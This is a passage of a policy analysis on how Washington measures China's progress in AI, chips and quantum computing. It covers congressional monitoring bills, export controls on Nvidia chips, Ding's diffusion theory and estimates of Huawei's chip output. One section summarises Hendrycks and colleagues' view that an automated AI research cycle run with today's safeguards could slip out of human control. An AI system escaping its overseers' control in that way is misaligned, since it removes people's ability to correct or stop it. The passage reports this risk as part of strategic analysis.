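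Harrigan also tried to make sure that the staff understood the technology. At least half of the technical employees working on AGI would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would spend at least 90 days at a time at leading AI laboratories and companies. This would help them judge what a Chinese result meant, but it could also make them sympathetic to companies that want contracts.

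The amendment gives the same official several other jobs, including developing countermeasures and studying whether the Pentagon should build AGI in a secret project. An official who hoped to run such a project would benefit from an alarming estimate of China's progress, and few outsiders could challenge the estimate because the assessments would be secret. The cell would also have to propose ways to avoid security threats created by the competition itself. This requirement is unusual in a defence proposal and worth keeping even if the rest is rejected.

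### What became of the defence and intelligence bills

Moylan tried the same route for his report, filing its text as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) a day after Harrigan's. Filing only requests a vote, and if the amendment passed, the two chambers would still have to agree to keep it in the final act.

The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate had its own version, and by 1 December the chambers had not agreed on a final one. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence act and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), which would tie the monitoring provisions to a much larger dispute. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described total defence spending as the hardest point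 in the negotiations and warned that the Pentagon might have to spend the whole year on stopgap funding.

Both versions of the FY2027 NDAA contain a good deal of oversight. Field (2026) compares the two bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and sees them as an attempt by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version has many reporting requirements and would limit some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Limiting travel is a cruder threat than cutting a budget, but it might get the AI Futures Steering Committee to finish its report.

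In the last weeks of the year, the strongest pressure was for tighter controls on chip sales. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final act, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such a ban would make it more important to know how quickly China was replacing American chips, but it would not provide a way to measure this.

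The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would have mixed effects on monitoring. Its sections on assessing the risks of exporting AI-related technology and on a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department could give the officials who decide on chip sales better access to secret evidence.

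The same bill would abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence agencies and close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit. It would also end a council that brings the director of national intelligence together with heads of departments. Its sponsors may be right that these bodies achieved little. But the senators originally complained that evidence stayed in separate departments, and the bill would remove some of the few people whose job was to work across them.

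Neither the proposed reports nor Harrigan's cell had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors of any bill still unfinished in January 2027 would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democrats in charge of both chambers and new committee chairs who have promised to investigate chip exports.

### Larger reorganisations

Some proposals would change who acts on the information as well as who collects it. In its 2025 annual report, the USCC recommended creating a single agency for economic statecraft, meaning the use of trade and financial measures for foreign-policy ends. The agency would combine BIS with other offices that handle sanctions and other controls, and give them better access to intelligence. Officials could then check a suspicious buyer against licence records, sanctions lists and intelligence reports without having to ask other departments.

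This would help most with smuggling. It would do less to produce unbiased evidence about whether the controls worked, because one agency would set them, enforce them and supply much of that evidence. The agency would also inherit BIS's focus on goods crossing borders, but quantum research or a new way of training AI models may involve no shipment.

In November 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, proposed something smaller: an Economic Security Center within the Commerce Department to give the government more expertise on supply chains and important technologies. The proposal came from its task force on economic security, led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and two others. An analytical centre would be cheaper and easier to create than a new agency. But within the Commerce Department it would face the same difficulty as the AI report, because its findings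 could embarrass the secretary who paid for it.

The White House added its own body in October 2026, when President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a Super Intelligence Force. Days earlier, leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord. The force's most likely duty is therefore to supervise American companies, and it is unclear whether the force will also compare them with Chinese ones. Clayton's position as intelligence director would give it access to the secret evidence that CAISI mostly lacks.

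### What a count of research papers can show

Politicians and journalists who want a quick answer about China often use the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank partly funded by the Australian government. The tracker is free, covers many technologies and uses the same method for every country.

For each technology, ASPI's researchers search a large database for relevant scientific papers published over five years. They keep the most-cited tenth and divide the credit for each paper among its authors. If three of a paper's four authors work in China and one in the United States, China receives three-quarters of a point and the United States a quarter. The country with the largest share of points leads that technology. The researchers also warn of a possible monopoly when one country is far ahead of the next and has most of the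 leading institutions.

In the December 2025 update, which covers papers from 2020 to 2024, China led in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight, including quantum computing. An earlier edition, which covered 64 technologies, found that the United States had led in 60 of them between 2003 and 2007. Even if the measure is flawed, a change that large shows that Chinese research has become far stronger.

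Research publications do not show which country has the better technology. The 2024 edition of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker put China ahead in research on the design and manufacture of advanced chips, yet Chinese companies still cannot match Nvidia's products or TSMC's factories. Chipmakers guard their methods for making difficult chips reliably as trade secrets, so their engineers' most valuable knowledge never appears in a journal. Some of the most capable AI developers have also become more secretive as their models have gained commercial value.

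Citations take years to build up, so a count ending in 2024 is a poor guide to a field in which companies release new models every few months. Scientists also tend to cite people from their own country. In 2024 the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found that this tendency was stronger in China than in any other major country, so citation counts make Chinese papers look more influential worldwide than they are.

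ASPI presents its results as a guide to where countries may be strong in future, and they are useful for that. A government could use them to decide which Chinese laboratories to watch or to identify research fields it had neglected, but not to decide how many chips to let Nvidia sell.

### Where the gap lies

Someone in Congress who wanted to know how much compute China will have for AI next year would have to add up four quantities:

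$$C = L + S + D + R$$

Here $L$ is the computing power of chips that China buys legally, $S$ of smuggled chips and $D$ of chips made in China, while $R$ is the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. BIS has the licence records for $L$. Investigators at the Commerce and Justice Departments know about some of $S$, and the intelligence agencies may know about more. Estimates of $D$ depend on the output and yields of Chinese factories, which the companies hide. Cloud companies in countries such as Malaysia hold much of the evidence for $R$.

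The problem is mostly one of coordination, since American officials already hold much of the evidence in separate places. The China AI Power Report Act would address this fairly well by requiring a single report on all four quantities, prepared in consultation with the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs. An expensive new office seems unnecessary for this. Even with better coordination, the government would still have to guess at Chinese yields, and it should publish a range instead of a single figure.

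A comparison also needs good information about the American side, which officials tend to take for granted. The Pentagon does not have to finish assessing its own major AI systems until January 2028, as Basumallik and colleagues note, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Some of its most advanced systems may have far fewer users. If nobody has measured how well the American armed forces use AI, Congress cannot tell from an estimate of China's progress which country is ahead.

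Quantum computing is covered less well than AI or chips. The main AI proposals overlap so much that Congress could pass just one and lose little. But the AI report bill mentions quantum computers only as possible hardware for AI, and neither the chip bill nor Harrigan's amendment would close this gap. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tests companies' claims about their quantum computers but not machines in Chinese state laboratories. The easiest improvement would be to add a chapter on quantum computing to the AI report.

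The existing arrangements are weakest on independence, which is also the hardest thing to provide. CAISI, BIS, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon committee all work for officials who have policies to defend. The USCC does not, but it lacks CAISI's ability to test models and BIS's power to question companies. The Office of Global Competition Analysis would not solve this, since White House officials would choose its subjects. Congress could do more by requiring the departments to give the USCC their unpublished figures and paying it to write a yearly assessment of whether American policy is working.

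## Does leadership in chips, quantum computing and AI decide national power?

Advocates of a monitoring body usually assume that the country leading in these technologies will be the more powerful one. The USCC wrote in its 2025 annual report that whoever leads in quantum computing and AI will control the encryption behind the digital economy, make possible new medicines, materials and sources of energy, and win an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage" in spying and in choosing military targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners' 2030 goal for quantum computing covers cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, and they want the United States to reach it before any adversary can use such machines against it.

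The commissioners group very different gains together. Reading a rival's secret messages helps a country most while the rival is unaware of it. A new drug or battery material soon spreads to other countries, because its inventor wants to sell it and competitors want to copy it. Better targeting helps until the other side learns to hide or shoot back. The claim that a gain is "persistent" therefore needs a separate argument in each case, and the most ambitious argument is about AI.

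### How a short lead could become a decisive one

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI could change which countries are powerful and how fast one could pull ahead. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

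One argument for the importance of AI leadership is economic. If AI agents can do skilled work without rest, a government or company can turn money into labour by buying chips. A country's economic weight would depend more on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI on, and less on the size of its population.

The military part of the argument concerns weapons that AI might help to invent. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once would let its owner dominate rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Sensors that revealed every submarine, or an effective missile defence, would go further by removing a rival's ability to strike back, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly".

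What could make the lead last is AI that does AI research by itself. They imagine a system that matches the best human researchers, works at 100 times their pace and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if all this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Suppose the leading country reaches this stage $g$ years before its rival, and progress then runs $k$ times faster than before. When the rival arrives, the leader is ahead by

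$$G = k \times g$$

years of progress at the old pace. With a lead of six months and a tenfold speed-up, that is five years' worth, which is why people who expect such a speed-up care so much about gaps of a few months.

By the same calculation, the rival also moves ten times faster once it reaches the same stage, so it still arrives at each new level only six months after the leader. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those six months to stop the rival, or if the rival never reached that stage.

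Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. Ten thousand artificial researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and might spend much of their time waiting for them. A country would still have to build and test a new weapon and train people to use it. A rival could steal the leading model or copy some of its abilities through distillation. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a bid for monopoly, including the AI "Manhattan Project" that the USCC had proposed, because they doubt that anyone could carry it out safely. They expect rivals to sabotage a project that threatened their survival, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They also think that a country starting a full-speed cycle of automated research with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

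So they give a reason to fear a decisive lead without showing that a country could get one. Their advice for ordinary competition is more conventional. They say successful AI adoption will help determine national strength, and that the United States should make more advanced chips at home. Jeffrey Ding, who disagrees with Schmidt about much else, holds a similar view.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

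In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding challenged what scholars call the leading-sector view, that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that a great power has reached the top "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Many arguments for beating China in chips and AI rely on some version of this view.

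Ding argues that use matters more than invention, at least for general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) summarises the view in Ding's book that long-run growth comes from spreading such a technology across many parts of the economy, and that this growth decides which countries rise.

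The process is slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required engineers who understood both electricity and the factory. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that train such engineers "skill infrastructure". A country with many of these engineers can benefit from foreign inventions, while one with few may not benefit much even from the inventions of its own excellent laboratories.

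On Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain this way in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the celebrated chemists, but American firms spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of their industry. Chang Che, reviewing the book for *The New Yorker*, noted that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with the country's rise.

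### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Ding's most recent historical case, Japan in the 1980s, is the closest to today's argument, since many Americans worried about Japan then as they now worry about China. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. If leading sectors decided national power, Japan should have overtaken the United States or at least kept catching up. Instead, American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s while Japan's economy stagnated.

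Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and further through American business, especially services, and that American universities trained many more people to work with them. The gains were slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A forecast made that year based on which country made the best chips would have picked the wrong winner.

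Several scholars, including Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), have tested this account in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan simply had too few people, and put its population at about a third of America's. Ding put it at about half, which is closer to the 1990 figure, but even at half, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the American economy.

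Ding replied that Japan was a real challenger, with about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output in the early 1990s. These figures must use different scales, because Japan had about half as many people, and 85 percent of the output per person would give it only about 43 percent of the total. The 71 percent probably uses market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong, and so exaggerates what Japan could produce.

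Kang's second objection is political: he blames Japan's slow growth, only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, mainly on its unwillingness to reform. Share and property prices had also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the banks took years to recover. These problems would have slowed Japan's growth regardless of how its companies used computers.

Population explains well why Japan never became the larger economy, but not why it stopped catching up in output per person. On output per person, Ding has a good argument against the leading-sector view, because Japan had the leading industries and fell back anyway. The case is weaker support for his own theory, since the banking crisis and the lack of reform could explain much of the decline. He also supports his theory by comparing computer use and software training across many countries.

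Kang warns that China, with about four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding answers that a very large population also costs a great deal in welfare and policing, so power depends on efficiency as well as size. He still thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI, because it has more software engineers throughout its economy and its companies adopt digital technology faster. He told The Wire China that political leaders were fixating on the wrong things in the AI race.

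### China's two feedback loops

Ngor Luong, a policy analyst on the USCC's staff, also thinks use matters more than many Americans assume, but is less confident that the United States is ahead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two ways China's AI could improve through use. The paper is staff research and does not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views.

The first loop involves open-weight models. Chinese developers publish capable models, other people download and adapt them, and the Chinese developers learn from the results, which makes their next models better and more popular. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, were Chinese. By then, developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

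The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to check its products for faults. The cameras and machines produce data that isn't available on the internet, and the manufacturer uses it to improve the model, which can then be used for harder tasks. China has the world's largest manufacturing base and subsidises AI adoption, so it could run this loop in more places than any other country.

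Export controls have little effect on the second loop. They restrict the advanced chips that developers need to train frontier models, but adapting a small model takes a fraction of that computing power, and the finished model can run on modest hardware inside the factory. In Luong's view, China could build a lasting advantage in industrial AI even if US controls held back its largest training runs.

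The evidence for the first loop is fairly good, though downloads show interest and not necessarily use. The evidence for the second is thinner. Luong's main example is a Guangdong factory where cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is useful but modest, and it came from using AI once. A feedback loop also requires the factory's data to make the next model better than its foreign competitors, and the example does not show whether that happened.

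Data from one factory may not help another much. Pictures of faulty circuit boards are of little use for training a model to spot faulty car doors, and manufacturers have good reasons to keep their data from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". The Chinese government has tried to change this by letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts and by setting up a national register of public data.

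Luong also gives figures that favour the United States. Microsoft estimated that 28.3 percent of Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3 percent of people in China, though its Chinese data were less complete. RAND found that American models received 93 percent of visits to leading chatbot websites in August 2025. Neither figure covers factories, where Luong thinks China is strongest.

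The spread of an open-weight model abroad also does not necessarily make its home country stronger. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and good enough. On Ding's theory, the productivity gain goes to the American economy. Luong is right to worry about security flaws and political censorship in such models, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides. This dependence is therefore weaker than China's dependence on imported chips.

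### Where being first matters most

Quantum code-breaking fits Ding's diffusion theory badly, because the first country to build a code-breaking machine could gain a great deal without anyone else in its economy using a quantum computer. One secret machine would be enough to read a rival's messages, including those that spies recorded years earlier but could not decipher at the time. The advantage would shrink as other countries replaced their encryption, which does depend on diffusion because thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries would have to change their systems. Drug discovery and materials science are more like ordinary industries, where a laboratory result earns little until someone can manufacture the product.

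In chips, power comes largely from being able to refuse a sale. American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme-ultraviolet light, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use it, so doing the early research was not enough to keep the industry in the United States. Washington has influence because the machines contain American parts and few other suppliers exist. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen criticise Ding's book for paying too little attention to this kind of dependence. A country could spread AI through every industry and still be in trouble if a rival cut off its chips. But refusing sales also gives the customer a strong reason to find a substitute, so the influence tends to weaken as it is used.

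A few months' lead in AI matters much less in industry. A hospital or machine-tool maker may need two years to organise its records, train its staff and change its procedures, and by then the US and China will both have several newer models. Price and reliability may matter more than the highest test score. According to Luong, in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a widely used composite of tests.

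Military and cyber uses of AI fall in between. A model that finds software flaws before anyone else could help an attacker for a short time. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws open for years, so a country six months behind could still find plenty to attack. A short lead probably helps more against well-defended targets, whose owners fix flaws quickly.

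Ding and those who believe in a decisive lead disagree mainly about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, since it can replace workers and speed up its own spread. If AI agents could do most of the work of fitting AI into businesses, the delay between invention and higher productivity might fall from decades to a few years, and the country with the best models would also have the best means of adopting them. Ding's historical cases cannot rule this out, because none of the earlier technologies could carry out its own adoption.

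### What a monitor should measure

If Ding is broadly right, a body that tests only the best models and counts only the most advanced chips could mislead Congress. It might report for ten years that the United States was six months ahead while Chinese companies got far more out of what they had. Luong complains that existing figures cover models' abilities and the resources that went into training, but give little idea of how companies use them. These indicators would fill more of the gap:

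| Question | Indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies use AI for real work? | Share of firms in each industry that use it regularly, and for how many tasks | American officials cannot survey Chinese firms |
| Can ordinary companies adapt it? | Trained engineers working outside the technology industry | Qualifications differ between countries |
| Does it raise output? | Output per worker in firms that use AI heavily, against similar firms that do not | The gains may take years to appear |
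| Do factory data improve later models? | Error rates on the same task over several versions | Manufacturers keep these figures private |
| Who could cut off whom? | Share of chips, tools and models from a single foreign source, and the time needed to replace them | Smuggling and remote access hide some dependence |
| How exposed are secrets? | Share of sensitive systems with encryption that can resist quantum computers | Many organisations do not know what encryption they use |
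| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Share of research tasks that AI completes without human help | Only the developers have the data |

Chinese official figures would need careful handling. The government reported that daily use of AI models rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in late 2025. But some applications use far more tokens than others for the same result, and there is no equivalent American figure. Local officials with adoption targets also have a reason to overstate adoption. Governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered data centres cheap electricity, yet centres in those regions were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in 2025.

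Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed Ding's book, asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides. A monitoring body could partly answer this by choosing a few tasks, such as inspecting welds or processing insurance claims, and finding out how many companies use AI for them and how well it works. Manufacturers with plants in both countries, such as carmakers, could help by comparing the same production step in each. Job advertisements would show which industries are hiring people with AI skills.

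Drezner's more basic objection is that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, so a monitor might follow the wrong ones. Ding replies that researchers have found ways to spot them early. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, searches patents for words connected with a technology and counts how many technical fields they appear in. A technology that appears in many fields is more likely to have broad uses. This search would be cheap to repeat every year for AI, quantum computing and later technologies, though it would miss work that companies keep secret.

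The long delay is harder to deal with. Drezner doubts that politicians will act on changes that take decades to affect national power. Ding admits that the benefits of wider adoption are spread thinly across the economy, while support for a single industry creates obvious winners. Chipmakers can lobby for a factory subsidy, but few people lobby for better technical colleges so that small manufacturers will be more productive in 2040. Yearly adoption figures by state and industry might give members of Congress local results to argue about.

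Adoption surveys should not replace tests of frontier models. A few months could matter most in code-breaking and self-accelerating AI research, and a yearly survey of factories would reveal neither. But CAISI already tests the models, and nobody in the federal government regularly compares how widely American and Chinese companies use them, so new money would probably achieve more if spent on that comparison. The senators could begin by adding ordinary companies' use of technology, at home and in rival countries, to the subjects in their bill.

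## How far behind is China in semiconductors?

Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip it began shipping in volume in 2025, is somewhat less powerful than Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. By that comparison, China trails by about three years. Quantity matters just as much. Chinese factories make far fewer advanced chips than TSMC makes for Nvidia, and they discard a larger share of what they make.

In its report of 18 November 2026, the USCC said China had yet to overcome bottlenecks in making advanced processors, memory and chipmaking machines, and in replacing CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

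### From design to a working chip

Chip design is the area where Chinese companies are closest to the leaders. Huawei and Cambricon have experienced engineers, and their main weakness is that they depend on the three American and German suppliers of design software. In May 2025 the US government stopped those suppliers from selling to China, then lifted the restriction several weeks later as part of a trade truce. Chinese firms such as Empyrean sell alternatives, but these do not yet cover every stage of designing an advanced chip.

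The table compares chips by total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. BIS restricts data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more.

| Chip | First sold | Total processing performance | Memory |
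|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 80 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | about 15,800 | 141 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | about 40,000 | 192 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 128 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 144 GB |

The figures for the Ascend 950DT come from specifications that Huawei published in September 2025. On this measure the newer chip is weaker than the 910C, but it has faster memory and handles the short number formats that developers often use to run trained models, so it may be better for some jobs. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027 if both companies follow their published plans. Analysts usually place Cambricon's Siyuan 590 near Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

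Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and used almost four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips, and Huawei's system uses five times as many as Nvidia's.

Manufacturing chips is much harder for China than designing them. SMIC, its largest foundry, cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines. Their light has too long a wavelength to draw the smallest lines in a single exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, SMIC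 is pushing these older machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's designs, often with low and inconsistent yields.

In December 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which cuts open chips to see how they were made, found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor using a process better than its earlier 7-nanometre one but still short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Names such as "5-nanometre" are labels for generations and no longer measure any part of the chip. TSMC has made 5-nanometre chips since 2020.

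China is also trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had a prototype that could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Al Jazeera's *من الرقائق إلى الوكلاء الأذكياء.. الصين تبني نظاما موازيا للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Huanqiu acknowledges a remaining gap with Korean and American firms, especially in this equipment.

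An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips wired together through the silicon. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China's main memory maker, CXMT, went from nothing to making DDR5, the memory in current computers, in about a decade. But by the latest estimates it had not yet mass-produced high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have sold for years.

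Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base. A mistake at this stage can ruin several good parts at once. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, lists packaging, advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory as the technologies to which China's access is "severely constrained".

Software is the slowest part to replace, because thousands of programmers have written tools for Nvidia's CUDA since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Companies can switch chip suppliers more easily for running a model than for training one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but after repeated failures had returned to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model.

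### How many chips can Huawei make?

Each Ascend 910C contains two large pieces of silicon called dies, and about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. If SMIC gives Huawei $W$ wafers a year and a share $y$ of the dies work, the number of finished chips is at most

$$N = \frac{W \times 80 \times y}{2}$$

Neither SMIC nor its customers publish yields, so an outsider's estimate of chip output can easily be wrong by a factor of two even with the right number of wafers. With 50,000 wafers, a yield of 20 percent would give 400,000 chips and 40 percent would give 800,000. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. In December 2025 Bloomberg put Cambricon's yield at SMIC at about 20 percent.

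Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not publish the evidence, which probably included intelligence. The market researcher IDC later estimated from sales that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI cards in 2025.

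These two numbers partly measure different things. Huawei sells cheaper Ascend cards as well as the 910C, and it can sell chips in one year that someone else made earlier. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei because another company placed the orders. That would be enough for up to a million 910Cs. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that requires foundries and packaging firms to check more carefully whose chips they are making.

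Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory before American restrictions took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for only 250,000 chips, however many processors SMIC made. Huawei says its Ascend 950 uses memory of its own design, but it has not explained who makes that memory or in what quantity.

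Kessler's figure therefore probably underestimates Huawei's sales, but it could still be fairly close to what China could make without foreign parts. IDC's figure is more useful for judging how much computing power Chinese companies have now. A forecast for 2028 depends mainly on the supply of SMIC wafers and Chinese memory, and those are the figures outsiders know least about.

### Export controls from 2022 to the H200 reversals

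In October 2022 BIS barred the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of the equipment needed to make similar ones. The rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and could still be sold there. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by total processing performance and performance density, which covered both chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the limits on factory equipment at the same time. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance under 2,400.

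In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list and extended its rules to more goods made abroad with American technology. The changes aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its effort to build a domestic chip industry, according to law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips sold almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

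The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security began considering such sales case by case in January 2026.

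The payments are legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a separate law bars BIS from collecting fees for export licences. The administration was also trading controls for concessions, which earlier governments had refused to do. In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended restrictions on a listed company to firms it owned at least half of. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

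Beijing was not keen on the H200 either, and it discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. By May 2026 none of the chips Washington had approved had shipped. The Taiwanese news story *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reported that Nvidia said in mid-November it would stop shipping to China its licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said on 12 November that there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. His remark followed a spy scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive.

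### What the military has tried to buy

According to SANA, Syria's state news agency, the USCC based its finding that China's military seeks Nvidia's best chips on an April 2026 assessment by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which used Chinese military procurement documents from recent years.

According to the Taiwanese account, procurement records show that military-linked units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, simulating nuclear weapons and developing AI. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, also recently obtained H200 chips and rented computing power.

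Chinese military procurement documents are good evidence of demand, because an army unit that asks suppliers for an Nvidia H100 chip is describing what it wants and has no reason to impress Americans. They are much weaker evidence of what the military has. A request may attract no bids, a contract may fall through, or a supplier may deliver something else. The documents could also understate what the armed forces own, because secret purchases do not appear in public records.

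The dates of the military's requests also matter. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 in China until autumn 2022 and the H800 until October 2023, although sales to the military were already restricted. A request for either chip while it was still on sale shows that the military wanted Nvidia's products, but the same request in 2025 would point to smuggling or old stock. Combining all the years makes evasion look more common than the records can establish.

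In 2022, researchers at the same Georgetown centre identified 97 AI chips in public Chinese military contracts from 2020, nearly all of them American-designed. Chinese internet companies buy hundreds of thousands. Limiting China's total supply would do little to stop an army that needs a few hundred chips for a particular laboratory. Such limits would matter much more if the military began training its own large models or ran AI on a large scale during a war.

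Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. That is hard to reconcile with the procurement records, at least for research. The military also has problems besides chips. The USCC noted that Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, realistic data as an obstacle to teaching drones to recognise their surroundings.

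### Smuggled and rented chips

In April 2026 the House select committee on China accused Chinese buyers of using "sophisticated smuggling networks", according to *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies on press reports and other public evidence, and people in the trade have strong reasons to lie.

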